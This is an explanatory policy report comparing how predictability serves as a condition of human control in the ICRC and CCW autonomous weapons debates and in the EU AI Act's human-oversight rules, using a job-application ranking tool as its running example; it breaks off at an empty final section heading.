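# Predictability as a Condition of Human Control: Autonomous Weapons Debates and the EU AI Act's Oversight Rules

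## What do predictability, reliability and human oversight mean in the two sets of rules?

Predictability is the degree to which people can know in advance what a system will do and what effects that will have. It matters to regulators because many rules for automated systems rely on a human supervisor, who may have little basis for deciding when to step in if the machine's next action is unknown. Diplomats in Geneva are debating this problem for weapons that choose their own targets. Separately, the European Union has passed a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education.

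No legal text joins the two sets of rules. Comparing them therefore means comparing two ways of reasoning, and any claim that one borrowed an idea from the other needs evidence. Their terms also differ. In the weapons debate, *human control* means the judgement and influence that humans must keep over the use of force and its effects. In the Act, *human oversight* means that people monitor a system while it is in use, interpret its output, and can override or stop it.

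### The weapons talks and the ICRC's two definitions

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. States discuss these weapons in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary weapons.

Much of the argument is about how to apply existing international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including calling off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Each rule requires a judgement about particular circumstances,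 and someone who launches an autonomous weapon makes that judgement before knowing exactly when, where or against what it will fire.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, treats predictability as a condition of human control. In a statement to the expert group's March 2019 session, the ICRC (2019) defined the predictability of an autonomous weapon as knowledge of how it will behave "in the circumstances of use" and what effects will follow. Reliability means knowledge of how consistently the machine works as intended, for example without breaking down or causing unintended effects.

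Both definitions begin with the word "knowledge", so they depend on who has that knowledge. A weapon may be predictable to the engineer who built it but not to the officer who launches it. The ICRC puts the burden on those who plan or decide on an attack, who must understand what the weapon can and cannot do in the given circumstances.

According to the ICRC, both properties depend on the weapon's design (including its software), its task, the environment, and the interaction between the system and that environment. A weapon that its crew understood well in open desert can therefore become unpredictable in a town, even with the same software.

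The same statement also defines predictability more briefly as "knowledge of the consequences of use" and reliability as "likelihood of failure". The longer definitions are more useful, because someone can predict a machine's behaviour without predicting its consequences. Neither pair of definitions includes a numerical standard. The ICRC acknowledged that it is hard to quantify how much predictability or reliability the law requires, asked states for their views, and added that nobody can test an autonomous system against every input it might receive from its environment.

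### The AI Act: structure, exclusion and dates

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, such a system operates with some level of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act therefore treats adaptiveness as something an ordinary AI product might have, whereas the ICRC regards a weapon that can learn or adapt its targeting after deployment as inherently unpredictable, and unlawful for that reason.

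According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable (the practices it bans), high, limited, and minimal or none. Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product regulated under the other EU laws listed in Annex I, as with AI for robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, as it does exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment.

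High-risk systems must meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 sets out the general duty to comply. The others cover risk management (9), training data (10), technical documentation (11), logs (12), information for users (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Robustness means the ability to keep performing despite errors, faults or changed conditions.

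Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the example of the developer of a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses the tool. The provider must make the system fit for oversight, and the deployer assigns that oversight to particular people, whom this report calls overseers.

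None of this applies to weapons. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems from the Act where and in so far as public or private bodies market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, the legislators considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military and defence matters. The CCW talks belong to that body of law. If an army's image-recognition system later goes into civilian use, the Act applies to that use, because the exclusion covers only "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes.

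The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators cited the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates, and the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still listed them in December 2026.

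Older systems get further relief, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2026 hiring tool for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design does not change significantly.

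### The running example: a tool that ranks job applications

Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 400 applications. It uses software built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. The software compares each application with the job description, scores it out of 100 with a few lines of reasons, and ranks all 400. A recruiter sees the list and can open any application, move it up or down, or ignore the ranking. The software firm is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer.

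The tool is also *non-deterministic*, meaning it can produce different outputs from the same input. The recruiter might submit the same application twice and get scores of 71 and 78.

This is a high-risk use. Point 4(a) of Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a nearly identical example, an automated matching and ranking system that produces scores and lists such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review and override the ranking, but the Commission still classes the system as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

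On the Commission's reading, software that only arranges the information in CVs into a searchable database performs a narrow procedural task, so it qualifies for an exception from the AI Act's high-risk category. A tool that schedules interviews also qualifies. A program that a jobseeker uses to improve her own CV falls outside the category altogether.

These examples are not final law. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) carried a notice that the classification guidelines were a draft open to comment, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as draft guidance in November. Even so, the classification of a ranking tool seems unlikely to change, because Annex III explicitly lists the filtering of applications.

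### Four things "predictable" can mean

A recruiter, an engineer and a military lawyer may mean different things by a "predictable" system. At least four meanings are worth distinguishing. The labels below are working terms that do not appear in the ICRC's statement.

*Repeatability* means that the same input gives the same output. A deterministic system is repeatable, but it can still fail where no one expects it to. Suppose the employer had bought a simpler tool that counts how many words from the job advertisement appear in each CV. The tool would always give the same CV the same score. But if it read straight across the page, it would scramble the text of a two-column CV and score it close to zero every time, even though nobody at the software firm or the employer had foreseen the mistake.

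A *known error rate* is how often a system errs over a defined set of cases. Suppose the provider tests the language-model tool on 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already sorted into "interview" and "reject", and the tool disagrees with them on 40. The recruiter can now expect about 4 mistakes in every 100 similar applications, but she does not know which 4 the tool will get wrong. She also has to trust that her applications resemble the tested ones. If the provider tested only applications for software jobs, the 4% is a poor guide to how often the tool will err on applications for a nursing post.

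An average can hide very different machines, and a little arithmetic makes this clear. Write p₁ for the chance that the tool misjudges the first application, p₂ for the second, and so on up to N applications. The error rate is the mean of those chances:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Tool A has a 4% chance of misjudging any application, whatever its content. Tool B is certain to misjudge 40 particular applications in the 1,000 (for example, those with a two-column layout) and to judge the other 960 correctly. Both have an error rate of 4%.

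The two tools need quite different supervision, though. If the recruiter runs tool A three times on each application and takes the majority verdict, the error rate drops to about 0.5% (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.0047), provided that its errors are independent. Doing the same with tool B leaves all 40 mistakes in place, because it repeats them on every run. But once somebody notices the pattern in tool B's mistakes, she can remove them completely by reading all the two-column CVs herself. Tool A's mistakes have no such pattern. Real tools probably mix the two kinds of error, in proportions that a single percentage cannot show.

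If the recruiter spotted tool B's pattern beforehand, she would have *foreseeable failure*, which means knowing which kinds of case a system is likely to get wrong. She can have this without either of the first two properties. For example, the provider may have warned her that the language model often misreads foreign school grades, though nobody has counted how often and the scores vary from one run to the next. The warning still helps her, because she knows which applications to check. But this knowledge covers only the weaknesses somebody has already found.

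That leaves *foreseeable effects*, which means knowing what a system's output or action will lead to in its actual setting. Suppose the employer invites the top five applicants to interview and automatically refuses everyone else the same evening. Anyone can then foresee that the applicant ranked sixth will be refused, even if the ranking itself is erratic and untested. If instead some recruiters read all 400 applications and others stop at the fifth, the effect of even a perfectly stable ranking will depend on the recruiter, and the software firm cannot tell from its own tests what that effect will be.

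The same gap exists in weapons, with worse results. A munition that fires at any vehicle matching a certain radar profile may behave repeatably, and its makers may have measured its error rate carefully, but the commander who launches it still does not know which vehicle will drive past or who will be standing beside it. The ICRC's remarks on operational limits closely fit this sense of predictability. It notes that the consequences become more predictable when users confine a weapon to a small area, a short time and an environment that changes little. None of these limits requires a change to the software.

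The ICRC's definition of predictability covers two of these four senses, foreseeable failure and foreseeable effects, because it includes both how the weapon will function in the circumstances of use and what will result. Its definition of reliability is closest to a known error rate. Neither definition includes repeatability. That seems logically right, because a system can vary in ways that make no difference. If an applicant's score moves between 71 and 73 and the cut-off is 50, the decision is the same. Repeatability does make the other kinds of knowledge easier to get. One test of a deterministic system shows what it will do with that exact input, whereas one run of a non-deterministic system shows only one of the answers it might give.

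## Why do the ICRC and weapons campaigners make predictability a condition of human control?

The ICRC's case for predictability begins with the attacker's duties under international humanitarian law. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon still has to judge whether its strikes are lawful, although she does not know what it will hit. The ICRC concludes that she can make that judgment only if she can predict what the weapon will do.

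### The argument in four steps

The fullest version of the argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 that the organisation later reissued with an executive summary. Combined with the 2019 statement, it runs as follows:

1. The rules on attacks bind people. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot hand that judgement to a machine.
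2. The user of an autonomous weapon must make this judgement before she activates it, because afterwards the weapon selects and strikes targets without her. She must therefore judge every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
3. She can do this only if she knows, with reasonable certainty, how the weapon will function in that setting and what will follow.
4. If the weapon's design denies her that knowledge, she cannot aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects. Customary IHL (rules that bind states because of their consistent practice, even without a treaty) already prohibits weapons with this defect as "indiscriminate by nature". A weapon that is "unpredictable by design" is therefore beyond human control and unlawful.

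The ICRC compares using such a weapon to blind firing. It applies the same reasoning to weapons whose design is acceptable. If an officer activates a weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier in an area where she should expect civilian vehicles to set it off, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate, even though the same weapon might be lawful elsewhere.

Much depends on what counts as an "attack", which lawyers dispute. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack that begins at activation. It points out that people cannot make the legal assessment later, and that an existing treaty on mines applies several rules from the moment someone lays the mine. A government could reply that the weapon's whole operation is one attack, which would let the commander weigh the military advantage of all the strikes together. The ICRC accepts this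 only when the strikes are closely related, for instance when several weapons hit radars to disable one air-defence system.

The ICRC argues that users can meet the demand to judge every possible strike only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small. The number of strikes matters because each one adds to the risk of an unlawful hit. If each strike has a 99% chance of hitting a lawful target, and the chances are independent, the risk of at least one unlawful hit rises from 1% for one strike to about 18% for 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰).

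### Why a simple weapon can still be unpredictable

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report that draws on a meeting with independent experts, distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which a weapon works, and in the broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it.

An anti-personnel mine might go off every time something over a certain weight presses on it, making it very reliable and its process easy to predict. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. According to the ICRC, this kind of unpredictability caused the severe harm to civilians that led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

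An autonomous weapon can be broadly unpredictable even if it runs on simple, deterministic software, because something in the environment triggers it. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules that engineers write, can also make the weapon's process unpredictable, because users may not know which features of the environment it is reacting to.

The ICRC proposes different remedies for the two problems. Users can reduce uncertainty about the environment by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. The ICRC said in the 2019 statement that uncertainty about the software "would raise concerns in all situations".

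That last claim seems logically too strong. If the only objects within a weapon's range are enemy tanks, even a very erratic weapon can only hit a tank or miss. Its user can predict the range of outcomes well enough to judge whether they are lawful, even without being able to predict the process. The ICRC has a partial answer, because the legal test for an indiscriminate weapon depends on its normal or expected circumstances of use, and real battlefields seldom contain only lawful targets. Still, the example suggests that sufficiently tight limits on use could sometimes make up for opaque software.

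### Supervision, predictability and limits on use

The 2019 statement set out three elements of human control: human supervision with the ability to intervene, predictability together with reliability, and operational constraints.

Supervision means watching both the weapon and the target area. The operator needs a communication link that lets her change the targeting criteria or cancel the attack, and enough time to use it. Without these she could not fulfil her duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

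The ICRC doesn't think supervision is enough by itself. Operators can trust a machine too much (automation bias), or may not know what state the system is in when they have to intervene. According to the ICRC's technical report, supervised air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

Supervision also depends on predictability. An operator who leaves a robot to work by itself and intervenes only when necessary has to know how it will behave to tell when she will need to intervene. The technical report calls this "predictive control" and adds that it requires a predictable environment too. Without this knowledge, she has to react to problems after they appear, which works only if she has enough time. This point isn't specific to weapons, though the wider argument may not fit civilian AI.

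Operational constraints are limits on the weapon's task, its targets, the force it uses, its environment, how long it operates and how far it moves. A made-up example shows how much limits on time and area can matter. Suppose that civilian lorries resembling the weapon's intended target pass through each square kilometre of a region at random, on average once every 100 hours. A weapon that covers one square kilometre for half an hour has about a 0.5% chance of meeting such a lorry. If it covers 50 square kilometres for six hours, it will meet an average of 50 × 6 / 100 = 3 lorries, and the chance of meeting at least one is about 95% (1 − e⁻³).

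Limits on targets address a different uncertainty, whether the user's legal judgement will still be valid when the weapon fires. A tank or a warship is a military target by nature. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they are using it, and similar lorries may be carrying fleeing families. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It gives the example of a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature and other features, and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger.

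Armed forces already observe many of these limits. The technical report cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study that found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of these protect ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, and human operators supervise almost all of them. The ICRC wants to turn this practice into law before armed forces move away from it. However, it said in 2019 such constraints would generally not be enough by themselves, except in "the narrowest of circumstances".

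### How the position became a proposed ban

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits on autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules (ICRC, 2021). These would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. They would restrict other autonomous weapons by target, duration, area and situation of use.

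The word "sufficiently" matters because, in the same document, the ICRC accepts that some unpredictability is inherent in every autonomous weapon. A ban on all unpredictability would ban all of them, including the missile defences that navies already use. The requirement to explain a weapon's effects also supports accountability, because it is hard to hold anyone to account for an unlawful strike if nobody can say why the weapon struck a particular person.

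The October 2025 paper keeps the proposed ban and adds detail on particular technologies. The ICRC worries that a weapon that uses machine learning may start to function differently after an attack has begun, and so use force in ways its user did not foresee. Such changes could also undermine the legal reviews that states party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must carry out on new weapons. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if its functions for selecting or engaging targets change. It is hard to see how a state could do that for a weapon that adjusts its targeting in flight.

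The paper also discusses swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another. A swarm may show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from its members' interactions and that nobody programmed into any one of them. Predictions about complex swarms would have to rest on "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". A commander would therefore know only how likely various results are, and only if the surroundings match what the planners expected. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the weapon's effects on that basis.

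The ICRC's position is not fully clear. In the paper's paragraph on swarms, it concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, but it doesn't make clear what it thinks of swarms that follow fixed rules. It also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to have unpredictable effects, without saying whether the software must still be learning. Engineers can train an image recogniser and then freeze it before launch. It may still be opaque, but the objection that its functioning changes during an attack doesn't apply. The ICRC has also slightly softened its wording on weapons that do keep learning. In 2019 it said that they "would be" unlawful, whereas in 2025 it wrote that they would "likely" be indiscriminate.

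Military lawyers still debate how much opacity matters by itself. The first of ten questions in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a post on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute for the law of war, is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

### Article 36, Human Rights Watch and UNIDIR

Article 36, a British campaign group, has done much to develop the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for the weapons talks of April 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer tells her to, without understanding what is going on, isn't exercising substantive control.

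Roff and Moyes then listed the requirements for control, starting with predictable, reliable and transparent technology, followed by accurate information for the user, timely human action with the possibility of intervention, and accountability. Like the ICRC, they hold that predictability depends on the context as well as the machine. Outcomes are generally harder for a commander to predict in a more complex environment, over a wider area or during a longer operation. Makers therefore have to supply guidance and constraints on where people may use the technology.

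They differ from the ICRC in treating control mainly as a matter of degree. They write that control "is enhanced" if the technology is predictable, but that predictable technology can't ensure control unless the user also understands what she is trying to achieve and where. Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly wrote that autonomous systems may sometimes respond unpredictably and are outside human control to the extent that they do. On this view, a weapon can be partly under control, so calling it "unpredictable" doesn't settle whether states should ban it.

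Human Rights Watch gives predictability a smaller role. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), its memorandum with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, bases the case for human control on human dignity, compliance with the law and accountability. The two organisations argue that machines can't understand the value of a life. If so, a machine that selects people to kill would be unacceptable even if everyone could predict exactly whom it would select.

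The campaigners' accountability argument involves foresight. A commander is usually responsible for her subordinates' crimes because she could have prevented or punished them, and she can do neither with a robot that acts independently. They argued that if the law required meaningful human control, she would know how the decision was made and could stop an unlawful attack.

Human Rights Watch later made predictability and meaningful human control separate demands in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whereas the ICRC and Article 36 treat predictability as part of control. Human Rights Watch's demand for control includes keeping a system's speed and scale within its users' cognitive capacities. The organisation also calls for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all military systems.

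The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies these questions without campaigning for a ban. Its main work on the subject, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. These are separate properties. Someone might know from long experience that a system always flags a certain kind of vehicle but not know why. She could predict its output in familiar cases, but she would have little to go on when a new kind of vehicle appeared.

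UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also identifies poor, scarce or biased data as a source of unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law. The problem therefore extends beyond weapons that keep learning, since a model that has stopped learning can also have learned the wrong thing from bad data.

### How much predictability is enough?

A critic can object that a legal condition is of little use if nobody knows when a weapon meets it. The ICRC's 2019 statement gave no number, and neither does its later wording, such as "sufficiently" predictable and a "reasonable degree of certainty". Roff and Moyes conceded that it may be difficult to specify in detail what is "sufficient", and that where to draw the line is a political choice. According to Holland Michel's UNIDIR study, *Mystery Machines*, there was not enough clarity when it was published about how anyone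 could measure or enforce appropriate thresholds.

In practice, governments could judge their own weapons leniently. Suppose two states test the same drone and find that it picks the wrong vehicle in 2% of trials. One could call it sufficiently predictable and the other unlawful, without either misreading the rule.

The ICRC, by contrast, gave the lack of a clear threshold as one of its reasons for asking states to agree on limits. It could also point out that IHL already relies on standards without numbers. No treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive", but commanders still apply that standard. A single figure might even be harmful, because the ICRC holds that people should tolerate less autonomy as the task and the environment become more complex. An error rate that is acceptable for a weapon shooting down rockets over open sea would be far too high in a town.

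These replies show that a rule can work without a number, but decades of military manuals and legal argument have helped define "excessive" harm, while "sufficiently predictable" has had very little such work. The ICRC's better answer is probably its list of limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes, because other people can check how long a weapon operated much more easily than whether its user predicted its effects.

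### Artillery scatters too, and it is lawful

Armies use artillery lawfully even though nobody can predict exactly where a particular unguided shell will land. If the ICRC's argument ruled out every weapon whose exact effects are unknown, it would rule out artillery as well.

The answer lies in what the user chooses. As the ICRC points out in its technical report, with other weapons the user picks the specific target, time and location at the point of launch, even if the weapon takes some time to arrive. The shells then scatter around a point that she has selected. Artillery crews can also measure the scatter. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point and that the scatter follows a circular bell curve. The share that lands within a distance R (in metres) is then:

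1 − 2^(−(R/100)²)

That gives about 94% within 200 metres and 99.8% within 300 metres. The officer can draw a 300-metre circle on a map and check whether it contains a school. If it contains many civilians, the rules on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks may forbid her to fire, so the law does take the scatter into account.

A commander using an autonomous weapon that searches a wide area for vehicles can't mark out a small area where the strike will land, because the location depends on where a matching vehicle turns up. This explains why the ICRC can accept probabilities for shells but distrust them for swarms. The scatter of shells depends mostly on the gun, the ammunition and the weather, and crews have measured it many times. Predictions about a swarm depend on what it will encounter, including enemy attempts to deceive it.

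The objection still has some force because the difference is one of degree. An autonomous weapon that works for two minutes inside a 300-metre circle leaves its user about as uncertain about location as the gun does. The ICRC's proposals allow for this. They would restrict such a weapon without banning it, provided its functioning is understandable and it doesn't target people.

### The American approach: testing and human judgement

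The United States relies more on engineering and testing. Its main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* cites the first version, dated 21 November 2012, and the department reissued the directive in 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing, to make sure that the weapons work as expected. It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't ban unpredictable weapons as a category.

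There is a reasonable case for this approach. The right level of human involvement may differ between a ship defending itself against missiles and an aircraft attacking a convoy, and a flexible phrase allows for that. Testing also provides evidence about how a particular weapon performs. A frozen image recogniser that does well in thousands of realistic trials might be safer than a crude rule-based sensor, but a ban on machine learning would exclude it.

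The ICRC doubts that testing can be relied on this heavily. According to the technical report, testers can't try every input or know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. Computer simulations help only if their designers already know which scenarios are critical and can recreate them accurately.

Even a perfect test record leaves uncertainty about how a weapon will behave in war. A weapon that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because a weapon with that rate would get through 300 independent trials without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The results also apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. If the weapon keeps learning after the trials, the results apply to an earlier version of it.

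Both sides nevertheless want users to know how a weapon will behave, and the ICRC also wants rigorous legal reviews before a weapon enters service. They disagree about whether developers can learn enough about a weapon's behaviour through testing beforehand, or whether some designs make this impossible. The American phrase raises the same problem, since an operator can hardly exercise judgement over a strike she could not anticipate.

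Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that the machines will comply with the law better than people do. In its 2021 position, the ICRC replied that this is the wrong comparison because a person uses the weapon in either case. It said states should instead compare people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they don't specifically choose. The ICRC is convinced that the second group will find it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of their attacks.

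The comparison is fair, but its result is partly empirical, and the ICRC supports its answer by reasoning about how the weapons function, not with measurements. A tired crew may misidentify the target it chooses. If a narrowly limited autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes in the same place, the ICRC would need to show why the user's ignorance of the exact target should outweigh the civilian lives saved.

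## What happened to predictability in the autonomous weapons texts of 2024 to 2026?

The CCW expert group needed wording on autonomous weapons that both the ICRC's supporters and the United States could accept. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", the building blocks of a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals into a "rolling text" that he kept revising. He removed a clause on predictability, put it back in a different part of the document, and then cut one of its four terms in the last week of talks.

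### Where the clause began

The clause called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use", as Human Rights Watch later quoted it. A weapon is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards what it did, and explainable if they can understand why.

In the rolling text, Box III held the prohibitions and a list of measures for keeping human judgement and control, while Box IV held measures covering a weapon's whole life, such as legal reviews, testing and training. The clause seems to have been in Box III. Human Rights Watch complained about its removal while discussing that box's control measures, and Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, asked in its statement *Box IV* (2026) for the concepts to be "restored to box 3".

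Neither organisation said which version it meant, but it was probably the one of 12 May 2025, because the list of drafts in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows only revisions to Box I, the definition of the weapons, in the months after May. The exact subparagraph is less certain. The control measures, including the predictability clause, were probably in paragraph 6 of Box III, because the ICRC cites a limit on targets from the May text as paragraph 6D of that box.

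### The December 2025 deletion

The clause is missing from the 18 December version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Under the control measures in paragraph 7B of Box III, states should instead ensure that a weapon's effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by those responsible for its use, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Paragraph 2 also prohibits using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

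This kept the part of the ICRC's definition of predictability that concerns a weapon's effects. Under another measure, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. That covers the case that most worries the ICRC, a weapon that keeps learning during an attack.

The texts dropped any explicit demand that the weapon work consistently, or that people be able to explain and reconstruct what it had done. Suppose a naval officer sends a drone with an opaque image recogniser to search one square kilometre of sea for ten minutes, and an enemy warship is the only vessel there. The drone will hit the warship or hit nothing, so the officer can anticipate its effects. But if it flies past the warship, the December control measures don't require anyone to be able to find out why.

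Human Rights Watch wanted the old paragraph back because it considered those four characteristics essential to meaningful human control over force. Stop Killer Robots argued in March 2026 that users can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without them. It proposed putting the concepts in Box IV if they did not return to Box III.

That fallback had a drawback, because Box IV began by saying that states should take its measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Both organisations wanted those words deleted, and Human Rights Watch objected that they gave the life-cycle measures less weight than the rest of the text.

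Stop Killer Robots also doubted that the "realistic simulations" recommended in Box IV would tell states much about complex weapons, saying that such tests could only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This objection goes too far if the difficulty is randomness alone, because testers can run one scenario several hundred times and count how often the weapon makes a mistake. The objection is more convincing for weapons that react to many features of their surroundings, since testers would have to think of the right scenarios first.

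### Its return among the life-cycle duties

In den Bosch restored all four terms in the draft final report of 7 July 2026, but he put them in paragraph 39(c), among the life-cycle duties. Paragraph 36 covered human judgement and control and had its own list of measures. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the clause now concerned the weapon's "operation and functioning", including how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The earlier version had concerned the weapon's effects.

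The ICRC did not object to the new position. It called the life-cycle duties essential to meaningful human control and urged states to keep them. It also held that 39(c) and paragraph 32, which bans using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, together put the existing law on indiscriminate weapons into practice. It asked for two additions, a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature.

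Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, likewise welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations as a valuable framework.

### The argument over the wording in September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations used speech recognition to produce the published transcripts of the formal meetings and does not treat them as official records, so their wording may differ slightly from what delegates said.

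In August the chair had suggested two changes to the clause, which temporarily became paragraph 40(c). On 2 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he had removed the word "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous. He had also added the weapon's effects, since the July draft required only its operation to be predictable. The second change was important because a weapon such as a mine can operate predictably while its effects remain unknown.

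Russia replied that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to help define them, but said it would have difficulty agreeing to a text that merely mentioned them.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. Under the paragraph on human control, people were to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they could do this only if they could anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and that their judgement would mean little unless the weapon consistently behaved as anticipated. Other paragraphs called for individual accountability and for investigations, which depended on traceability and explainability. On this view, the four terms connect control with accountability wherever they appear in the document.

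The chair circulated a revised draft the next day. The clause was 39(c) again, because he had deleted an earlier paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. The new text omitted "explainable", restored "adequately" but only before "reliable", and moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence.

The chair had also changed the opening of paragraph 39. States would no longer have to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, only that those capabilities "can be understood". He explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is weaker than the ICRC's position that those who plan or decide on an attack must themselves understand the weapon's capabilities.

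That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States said it would prefer to delete 39(c). It was willing to work with the concepts but expected that to take much more effort. Israel supported deletion. It objected particularly to "traceable" and said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with IHL.

Türkiye objected more narrowly that, without a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably" before "predictable", the clause could be read literally as requiring a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. Türkiye was right about the literal reading, and the ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree. But a qualifier leaves open how much predictability is enough, the question the ICRC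 and Article 36 had already failed to settle.

Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL, for example when estimating harm to civilians, if it could not predict the effects of the weapon it wanted to use. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the concepts, and several of them regretted the loss of "explainable".

A speaker from Nottingham University proposed the missing definitions. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating a weapon's "outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use, and reliability would mean the probability that it functions correctly. The proposal would have met part of Russia's objection, although its definition of predictability does not directly cover consequences, which the ICRC's 2019 definition includes. With no compromise in sight, the chair set the paragraph aside for further work.

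### What the group adopted

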